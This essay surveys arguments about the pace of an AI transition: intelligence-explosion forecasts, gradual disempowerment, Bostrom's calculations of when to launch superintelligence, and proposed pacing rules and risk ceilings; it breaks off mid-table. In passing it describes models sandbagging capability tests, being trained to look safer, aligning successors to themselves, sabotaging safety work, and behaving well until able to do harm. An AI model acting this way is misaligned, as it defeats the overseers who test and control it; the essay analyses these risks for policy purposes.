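MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, it will more likely than not drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, unless countries agree to slow down. They define a century's worth as the progress another hundred years would bring at roughly the rate of the last hundred.

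In early 2025 they estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the supply of chips to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends allow about 25 times as many AI workers each year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. This gap matters little while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, its growth rate largely determines how fast total research effort grows. They expected AI to reach that point within two decades, and perhaps within one.

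For the decade after that, the paper's conservative scenario assumes that training runs can't get bigger, that no software feedback loop occurs, and that the other trends slow by about 30 per cent. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or roughly ten-million-fold in ten years. (A later passage gives ten-billion-fold.) In the aggressive scenario, it grows about a hundred-trillion-fold.

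To convert effort into progress, they use a model like the one Jones published in 1995, in which ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. A century of growth at 4 per cent multiplies research effort by about fifty. They estimate that fitting the same progress into ten years would take about a 600-fold increase, because most of the extra effort arrives near the end of the decade. They round this up to a thousand, then allow another factor of ten for physical experiments and equipment, which AI can't speed up as easily as thinking. The resulting 10,000-fold increase is still far below a ten-million-fold increase, which in the model would bring over three hundred years of progress if thinking were the only limit on research.

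The margin is smaller than it looks because these quantities compound. Growth of 2.5-fold a year reaches nearly 10,000-fold in ten years, so the conclusion would fail if AI research effort grew about half as fast each year as in the conservative scenario. The factor of ten for experiments is also a guess. No amount of thinking would be enough if it could not replace experiments at all, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggested for AI research.

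Progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse average it over all fields, so a century's worth could combine enormous advances in mathematics, computing and simulated biology with much smaller ones in medicines that need long human trials. Societies might therefore have to deal with new surveillance methods well before they had the new medicines.

They replay the years since 1925 at ten times the speed to show what this would mean for decisions. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The tenfold speed matters because people would still think at their usual pace;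 if they sped up equally, it would make no difference. It would be as if the past century's inventions had arrived on schedule while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

For most of the problems MacAskill and Moorhouse list, at least part of the work has to be done before there is an aligned superintelligence to help. They accept that some problems can be left until then. For example, there is little point in searching for drugs by hand now if AI will soon do it much faster.

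| Challenge | Example | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems disempower people | No, because an aligned superintelligence is what people would still lack |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, insect-sized armed drones | Often not, because weaker AI may be enough to develop them |
| Concentration of power | A leader with a fully automated army | No, because whoever seized power would control the superintelligence too |
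| Damage to public reasoning | Persuasive falsehoods aimed at each individual | Often not, because AI may disrupt debate before it can repair it |
| Competitive pressure | Countries cut corners on safety to get ahead | Only partly, because agreements get harder as a winner emerges |
| Value lock-in | Permanent commitments, AI supporters who never waver | Only partly, because some chances to prevent it close early |
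| Digital minds | Rights for AI systems that may be conscious | Only partly, because the first laws may set lasting precedents |
| Space | Claims to asteroids and other star systems | Only partly, because early treaties can last for decades |
| Nanotechnology and tools for changing preferences | Machines that build with single atoms | Mostly, because these will probably come late |

An agreement to share power is the clearest example of an opportunity that could close. While nobody knows which country will build superintelligence first, each would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources afterwards than a 20 per cent chance of all of it, so they could agree in advance to share. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to agree. The agreement would work only if each country could trust the winner to keep its word, which MacAskill and Moorhouse concede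 is very hard to arrange.

Even when a problem can wait for a superintelligence's advice, people must be willing to take that advice, and a society might ignore it. Politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty, and in 2025 civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best AI models.

### Changing the order of inventions

Even if nobody can slow progress as a whole, people might still influence which technologies arrive first. Bostrom has argued for this since 2002 under the name "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, so that the protection is ready in time. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version in 2023 that he calls d/acc, where the d stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralized" and "democratic". He wants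 faster progress on tools such as vaccines, secure software and ways of checking information. He prefers tools that people can use to protect themselves, because he thinks a central authority that chose everyone's technologies would itself be a danger.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention some fairly obvious candidates for early development, including germ-killing ultraviolet lamps for indoor spaces, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems that detect new pathogens. All of these would be useful to have before engineered diseases become easy to make. Within AI, they would bring forward fact-checkers, forecasters and tools for negotiation. They point out that the order in which developers build AI products isn't fixed, and that companies choose among many possible projects.

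The usual objection is that nobody can predict the order well enough to improve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the major challenges and new ideas of the next hundred years. It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A country with a missile shield could launch a nuclear first strike without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was finished. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months, but the same skill could presumably be used to spread conspiracy theories.

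This is a good reason not to plan the whole sequence, but a weaker reason not to act on a few pairs of technologies where both the danger and the protection are already visible. Lamps and masks would be useful in an ordinary pandemic anyway.

Even when technologies arrive in a good order, societies need time to use them. Suppose a vaccine method would normally arrive five years before the pathogen it protects against. At ten times the speed, it would still come first, but only by six months, and factories would still have to make the doses. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest making some progress earlier. Faster work on algorithms now would leave less room for software to improve later, so the peak of the explosion would be lower. But this would use up quiet years in which societies could prepare, and it would help only if people made better use of the later years, when they would have more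 capable AI to advise them.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The most direct challenge to a slow singularity comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any sudden failure and even if no AI system ever seized power. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they have needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that ignores them all for long enough faces strikes, an empty treasury or mutiny.

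AI could remove that need one job at a time. A company replaces its analysts because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it pays more attention to what those companies want. People spend more of their time with AI companions and AI-generated films and news, which affects what they ask of politicians. Each change makes the others easier. This can happen without anyone being deceived, and every step may benefit the person who takes it. By the time people object, their objections may have little effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "value erosion". They note that competition has historically been a major force for progress, but that it might drive this change whether or not people end up better off.

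Aligned AI could warn people who didn't realize they were losing influence, but a warning would not remove the pressure to compete. A company that knows automation weakens everyone's position in the long run still loses customers this year if it doesn't automate. AI might also help by negotiating agreements that people could not reach on their own, but someone would have to use it for that purpose while people still had the power to enforce the agreements.

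Others have more faith in existing institutions. Simon, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, thought that markets might be enough if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that markets alone guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which could be true of a world in which one person has everything and eight billion are miserable, so a good outcome would depend mostly on redistribution. Simon agreed that redistribution was important and admitted that his first comment had not explained this. Redistribution would keep people comfortable and might leave them with real influence as owners. But it depends on the state remaining accountable to its citizens after it no longer needs them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

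Nobody can test the scenario yet, and voters may defend what they have more stubbornly than it implies. Pensioners in many democracies keep considerable political power without working. But they live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and no society has ever had an economy that could run almost entirely without its voters.

If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, people could lose control of a slow takeoff even if alignment worked. Governments could keep to an agreed twenty-five-year timetable and every AI system could do as its users asked, yet people could still end up with little say. A longer transition gives people more chances to notice and object, but it also gives institutions more time to stop depending on them. The pace condition could also fail along the way, because people who have lost their influence over companies and governments can't change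 the speed of AI progress.

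## Calculating the best time to launch superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the dangers of a long transition into state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, every year with nuclear weapons brings some chance of nuclear war, so twenty such years are about twice as dangerous as ten. A step risk comes from moving to a new level of capability, such as launching the first superintelligence, and doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

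Going slower therefore adds state risk, and it lowers step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer. Suppose the state risk is 0.5 per cent a year, and a superintelligence launched in ten years would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have about a 76 per cent chance of surviving both risks. If people waited another ten years and learned nothing, the chance would fall to 72 per cent. To keep it at 76 per cent, they would have to cut the step risk to about 16 per cent in that time. The best launch date is when another year of waiting would add as much danger as it removed. People can calculate that date only after deciding whose deaths to count.

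### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates the launch date that would be best for people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The patient might die during the operation, but without it the disease will probably kill them within months. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which other writers had used, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

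His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

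(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

The threshold is as high as 97 per cent because the model assumes that superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome, but some of Bostrom's readers worry more about permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If failure were bad enough to cancel out the value of 1,400 good years, the threshold would drop to about 49 per cent.

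Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a threshold of 97 per cent means only that launching at a lower risk, such as 96 per cent, would be better than never launching. It doesn't mean that people should launch at that risk, because they could also wait until the launch was safer.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

To find the best wait, let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Bostrom sets them at 1/40 and 1/1,400. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that safety progress lowers this risk continuously at a rate s, so that after t years it is p × e^(−st). At s = 0.1 the risk falls by nearly 10 per cent a year, and at s = 1 it falls by 63 per cent a year. A person's life expectancy, if the launch comes after t years, is

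E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p·e^(−st)) / m1

Everything before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that life expectancy is greatest when the launch risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + s)

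If the risk is already below this level, people should launch at once.

The formula compares two effects of waiting another year. The launch risk falls by about s times its current level, but each person also has a chance m0 of dying that year, which deprives them of a long life only if the launch would have succeeded. When the risk is 50 per cent, s is 0.1 and m0 is 2.5 per cent, waiting a year makes success about 5 percentage points more likely, while ordinary deaths lower each person's chance of a long life by about 1.25 points (2.5 per cent of the 50 per cent chance that the launch would have worked). Once the risk falls to 19 per cent, the gain and the loss are both about 2 points, so further waiting no longer helps.

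| s | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 50 per cent | Life expectancy with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | none | 700 years |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years | 709 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 899 years |
| 0.3 | 7% | 6.3 years | 1,111 years |
| 1 | 2% | 3.0 years | 1,269 years |

The wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. At s = 0.01, people would die of ordinary causes faster than research could make the launch safer. At s = 1, researchers would remove nearly all the danger within three years, leaving little reason to wait longer. In between, each year of research reduces the danger enough to justify the wait, while leaving enough to justify another year. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when s is about 0.08.

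So a short optimal wait can be a very bad sign. At s = 0.01, the best choice is to launch despite roughly even odds that everyone dies, because waiting would make a long life even less likely.

The exact launch date matters less than the value of s. At s = 0.1, launching five years too early or too late would lower life expectancy by only 3 to 5 per cent. A tenfold change in s makes a much bigger difference, but nobody has measured s, which describes how quickly the danger from a system nobody has built is falling. Counting how often a company's current models misbehave doesn't measure this. The models used to calculate the launch date also treat the launch as a single event, though Bostrom thinks superintelligence might enter the world gradually.

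The best launch date differs from person to person. With s = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives no wait for an old person with 8 years left to live and a wait of about 14 years for a child with 70 years left. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the wait.

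The result would change if life after seventy or so added little value, because young people would then have much more to lose from a failed launch than old people had to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects the idea that these years add little, and thinks people believe it mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. Even under present conditions, old people seem to value extra time. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their next year they would trade for excellent health, over two in three would part with a month or less.

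### Discounting, better lives and caution

The simplified case counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate, which makes later years count for less simply because they are later. He then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and finally adds an aversion to risk. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waits for a starting risk of 50 per cent:

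| Yearly fall in launch risk | Life-years only | With a 3 per cent discount rate | Discounting, and life twice as good | The same with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 142 years | none | 1.9 years |
| 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

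Discounting removes most of the value of a very long life. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. People who discount wait longer because they have less to gain from a successful launch. But if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, since each year of delay postpones the improvement.

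A better future justifies launching sooner, but only up to a point. At s = 0.1 and without discounting, people should launch at a risk of 19.4 per cent if success brings 1,400 years of ordinary life, and at 20 per cent if it brings an infinitely good life. Once the benefit is large enough, the decision depends almost entirely on the chance of getting it, which waiting can improve. So the promise of an enormous benefit is not by itself a reason to hurry. This also answers the objection that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, at least when safety progress is this fast.

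Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. To represent this caution, Bostrom assumes that each extra year is worth less to people who already have many, and he takes the strength of the effect from studies in health economics. Before discounting, a life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, instead of 35 times. This makes most of the best waits somewhat longer, but the accepted risks are still very large. If the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch, even with this caution, is when there is still a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

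These assumptions about value hardly affect the best wait if research can halve the launch risk each year. If research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait can range from zero to 29 years, depending on the assumptions.

### Why the best pause may come last

Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. Once they have AGI, they can study it directly, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects safety progress to surge just after AGI arrives, then slow as researchers run out of easier problems.

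In his scenarios, the launch risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. This removes about 30 per cent of the initial risk in the first 3.6 months and nearly half of it within 1.3 years. If AGI were available today with a launch risk of 50 per cent, and the risk fell by 5 per cent a year after the first 1.3 years, the best plan would be to pause for 1.3 years and then launch at a risk of about 26 per cent.

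Across the scenarios, the best pause is very often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are exactly the times at which Bostrom assumes progress slows down. The recommendation of a short pause therefore depends heavily on his guess that the burst of fast progress would be short. If it lasted several years, many of the best pauses would probably last several years too.

If people can also control how soon AGI arrives, the best plan is often to get there faster. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, the launch risk starts at 20 per cent, and safety work lowers it by 5 per cent a year until then. The best plan is to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people move quickly towards AGI and are ready to slow down before they deploy it widely. If the starting risk is 95 per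 cent instead, however, there is nothing to gain from arriving early.

This advice holds only if the burst happens no matter how fast people reach AGI. It might not happen if Carlsmith's worries about using AI for safety research are right. Developers also have to be able to stop when the time comes. Bostrom notes that it is unclear which company is ahead, and that the lead is only a few months. He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by driving research into secret or military programmes. He also says that his calculations alone don't support any particular policy.

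If people fix the length of a pause in advance, they also can't adjust it to what they learn during it. In another version of the model, people think the launch risk is equally likely to start at 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. They test the system whenever research has reduced its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails the test 30 per cent of the time. If people ran such a test at the start, a pass would lower their average estimate of the risk from 50 per cent to about 20 per cent.

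The best policy is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly. Testing raises the expected value of the outcome in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 4 per cent, partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

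In all these scenarios, though, a more dangerous system is more likely to fail its tests. An AI that behaved well only until it had a chance to do harm, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, might pass every test. People who updated their estimates according to the model would grow more confident with each pass, even though the results gave them no information about the danger that mattered most.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

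Bostrom's best-known earlier argument favours much more patience. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considers how much potential life is lost for each year that humanity delays settling the universe, and still concludes that a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years after a successful launch. Waiting a thousand years would lose a millionth of that future, and reducing the chance of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points would make up for it.

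Even so, the wait should end at some point, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom summarises, weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against this background hazard. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly background hazard. For example, if the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and a launch today has a 90 per cent chance of success, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about 0.09 percentage points.

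If h is the yearly hazard and the launch risk falls at a rate s, Binder's condition means launching when the risk reaches

h / (h + s)

This is almost the same as the formula for existing people, except that h, the chance that humanity is destroyed in a given year, replaces m0, the chance that one person dies in a given year. An average person's chance of dying is 2.5 per cent a year in Bostrom's model, and humanity's is presumably far smaller. The table compares the best waits when the launch risk starts at 50 per cent, using two made-up values of h.

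| s | Life expectancy of existing people | Survival of humanity, hazard 0.1% a year | Survival of humanity, hazard 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 170 years | 392 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 39 years | 62 years |
| 1 | 3.0 years | 6.2 years | 8.5 years |

If safety research is very fast, people who care only about the present generation and people who care about all future generations disagree by a few years about when to launch. If it is slow, the first group should launch today, while the second should wait for centuries. At s = 0.1, someone concerned with humanity's survival would launch at a risk of about 1 per cent, rather than 19 per cent, when the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year.

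Concern for future generations favours a long delay only if humanity is likely to last for a very long time after the launch. *High risk, low reward* points out that a high risk in every century lowers the expected value of later centuries, because humanity may never reach them. If humanity had a one-in-five chance of extinction each century, it could expect to complete about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would add only one. Reducing risk now is overwhelmingly valuable only if people can later eliminate most of the danger. Superintelligence might allow them to do that, but the case for patience then depends on the launch making humanity safe for a very long time.

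Extinction caused by AI may also differ from other kinds, because machines that destroyed humanity might go on to build a civilisation of their own. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts this with an asteroid strike that would kill everyone and leave no future civilisation. Someone who wants only to maximise total happiness, whoever has it, would need to know whether those machines could be happy before concluding that the future was lost. Most people would consider the outcome terrible anyway, because they care about human beings in particular.

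Another critique, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, rejects the special treatment of extinction and defends using the standard tools of policy analysis for AI, as governments do for housing, medicine and war. But those tools can't settle the disagreement by themselves, because using them also requires deciding how much future people count.

### Wealth, and the risk of growing slowly

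Economists approach the same choice by asking how much danger people should accept to become richer. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones considers AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction, and asks how long a planner should keep running it. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off.

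Suppose, for illustration, that AI could double everyone's income ten times, making them about a thousand times richer, and that the first doubling would make life 10 per cent more worth living. If every doubling added the same amount, life would become twice as valuable, and people could accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction. If each doubling added only half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 20 per cent, and they should accept no more than about a 17 per cent chance. Only the value people get from extra income differs between the two cases. People who are already comfortable have less reason to risk their lives for more goods, so they might reasonably want to go slower.

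Jones finds that people should tolerate much more total risk if AI also reduces mortality, because a second healthy century may be worth nearly as much as the first, even to someone who already has everything they want to buy. This makes his model closer to Bostrom's, where nearly all the benefit comes from extra years of life.

Growth might also make humanity safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) start from the common claim that we live in a "time of perils", in which technology has made catastrophe possible and civilisation will either become secure or perish. They analyse state risk first without policies to reduce it and then with them. They treat step risk, which they call transition risk, separately.

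If the dangerous period lasted thirty years, with a state risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the total risk would be about 14 per cent. If faster progress took the world through the same stages in fifteen years, the total risk would be about 7 per cent. In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner argued that growth can also help by making societies rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then lower the total risk even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

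The argument is much weaker for step risk, which is usually the main fear about superintelligence. Suppose launching superintelligence at the end of those thirty years would have a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. If hurrying raised that to 17 per cent, because researchers had less time for alignment, the increase would cancel the whole gain from the shorter period. So faster growth is safer overall only if the danger comes mainly from staying in a bad situation, or if growth funds enough safety work.

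### Who decides, and what else could save lives

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that Bostrom is right to weigh benefits against risks, but finds his argument for speed abhorrent. He objects that the calculations leave out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that they measure how long and how well people live rather than what people want. He thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life.

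Bostrom told critics online that the interests of existing people are only one part of his more complicated moral view. He thinks it useful to examine that part separately, just as his earlier papers examined the interests of future generations. He also argued that governments in practice put far more weight on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Haggstrom had anticipated this sort of defence and calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which an author encourages a bold conclusion and then retreats to a modest one when challenged. The paper's disclaimers are clear enough, but readers can remember and repeat its slogan more easily than its assumptions.

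Even a little concern for future generations changes the result substantially. In the worked case with s = 0.1, waiting 9.5 years maximizes life expectancy. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about twenty years, and the launch risk would fall from 19 per cent to 7.

Bostrom's method also treats a risk of human extinction as equivalent to the same expected number of deaths without extinction. He notes that his launch risk could also represent the expected share of the population that dies, so a one in five chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of one person in five. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 1.6 billion people so that everyone else could live for centuries, and many would think the risk of extinction even worse because it could leave nobody to continue anything.

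Bostrom's calculation also leaves out consent. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to support building superintelligence before anyone does it, though he doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable. A surgeon who correctly calculates that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still has to ask the patient, who can refuse without affecting anyone else's treatment. Nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence for themselves alone. A majority vote would be fairer than a decision by one company, but it would still impose the launch on the minority.

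Other readers asked why people should need superintelligence to live longer. Ordinary medicine might slow ageing, perhaps with help from weaker AI, and freezing or otherwise preserving bodies might give some people a chance of later revival. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, better medicine cuts the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available, even before anyone deploys it. If the launch risk is then 50 per cent, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. He adds that if people could foresee a large drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for AI to become safer.

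But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap because it could change the answer by decades. He told readers that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best wait, but that it has been slow so far, and that most people have shown little interest in having their bodies preserved. He also noted that civilisation might collapse while people waited. Still, in the worked case with s = 0.1, a tenfold fall in the ordinary death rate would lengthen the best wait from 9.5 years to about 34. Research on ageing could therefore make a slower transition much less harmful to people alive today.

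## Rules for limiting the pace, and what they can guarantee

Bostrom calculated when people should launch a superintelligence, but a government that accepted his answer would still need a way to make companies wait. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing. Pacing means deliberately setting when companies develop AI above a given capability level. About a week later, in August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four rules for American companies. The group had spent most of a week on the rules and called them tentative.

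### Four ways to hold a company back

The simplest rule is a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Inspectors would have to check that no chips were training or improving a model. A company could stockpile training data for use after the pause, or let a customer generate the data and then buy it from them. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on what customers do with their models. It regards the pause as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

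Another rule would require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving customers and to safety research. If those minimums were 70 and 25 per cent, for example, at most 5 per cent would be left for making models more capable. Inspectors could check the customers' share fairly easily, but most research probably mixes safety with capability, so a company could label it either way. The project proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that labelled capability research as safety research would then have to share the benefits with its competitors.

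Publication has a drawback too, since companies would keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, and safety research on other code might be less useful. The project suggests starting with a share of about 5 per cent, allowing exceptions for code that reveals a model's architecture, and raising the share once the system works. The government would adjust the shares after testing how capable the models were, so a company might train its models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could retrain a model on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and use AI to search the company's research records for signs of such training.

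Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could impose a lag, barring companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. Inspectors would have to examine newer models' work and decide whether it counted as AI research. If the rule exempted safety work, companies could try to pass off capability research as safety work. The rule would also need to define when training ends, because developers keep improving models after the main training run.

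A lag would give the public access to the newest models before those models worked on their own successors. It would also give people more time before an AI able to sabotage that work took part in it. A lag slows a fast takeoff much more than a slow one, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen have less reason to oppose a lag.

The last rule limits risk directly. Independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming months. The company would have to keep that chance below, say, 1 per cent a month. The project thinks this would be the best rule if governments could implement it well, because it rewards anything that makes AI safer. Companies might accept a design that was ten times less efficient but easier to control. If a company caught its model trying to align a successor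 to itself, this rule would give the company a reason to withdraw the model, whereas the other rules would only slow the work down.

But assessors can't count risk as they can count chips. Companies would press them for low estimates, and might train models to look safer than they are. A hostile government could use a high estimate to punish a company, and nobody could prove that the assessors were biased. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as losing control. It might mean that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre. It might instead mean that a billion people are dead, but governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then.

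The project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can do all software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner, but they all favour trying a moderate version now.

### What 1 per cent a month adds up to

The 1 per cent figure comes from a worked example, and the AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the numbers. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts eighteen months and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A cap on risk lowers that chance to about 40 per cent. A 40 per cent risk spread evenly over three companies and eighteen months is a little under 1 per cent per company per month.

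The cap would allow more total risk if it made the takeoff longer. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for thirty months, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that at least one caused a takeover. The project calls the threshold enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and a risk of 1 per cent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour. Even so, the project thinks companies might find it extremely hard to keep the risk down to 1 per cent while AI was changing so fast.

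### Promising both safety and speed

A government might want to promise both that the danger from AI will stay below a ceiling and that AI won't arrive so late that a rival could catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when the government could keep both promises.

In Gan's model, a company divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, is

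[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

where h is the state risk of running a model of that capability and k is the step risk of each further gain. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. Adding about 0.69 to S, the natural logarithm of 2, halves the hazard of every later model.

Gan bases the model's numbers on the AI Futures Project's example. At full speed, the company uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff. A month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. If the company put all its compute into safety, safety research would get twenty times as much compute but, because of diminishing returns, would progress only 2.74 times as fast. The hazard would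 then halve every 2.94 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month. This is a hazard rate, so it can exceed 1, and at 2.82 the chance of getting through a month is about 6 per cent. Gan's ceiling for all three companies together is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent each. The final model's hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers need to halve it 5.84 times. Each halving takes 2.94 months, for a total of 17.2 months.

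The takeoff may last at most thirty months, which is eighteen at full speed plus a year of permitted delay. The 17.2 months needed for the halvings is within this limit, but that figure assumes that the company does only safety research and that the research is as productive as in the scenario. At half that productivity, the halvings would take more than 34 months and the government would have to break at least one of its promises. Below 57 per cent of the assumed productivity (17.2/30), no pause, lag or timetable would let researchers produce the necessary knowledge in time.

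### Learn first, then replay

Gan also describes a policy that comes close to this limit. The company spends a year only on safety research, while its models stay at the level of the Automated Coder. It then follows the same path of development as at full speed, but a year later. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the research effort that originally took half its compute now takes an eighth, and the other seven-eighths can go to safety. The table compares this policy with two less demanding versions, measuring productivity relative to the scenario.

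| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Five-year services lost | Two-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling in the scenario | none | none | 75% |
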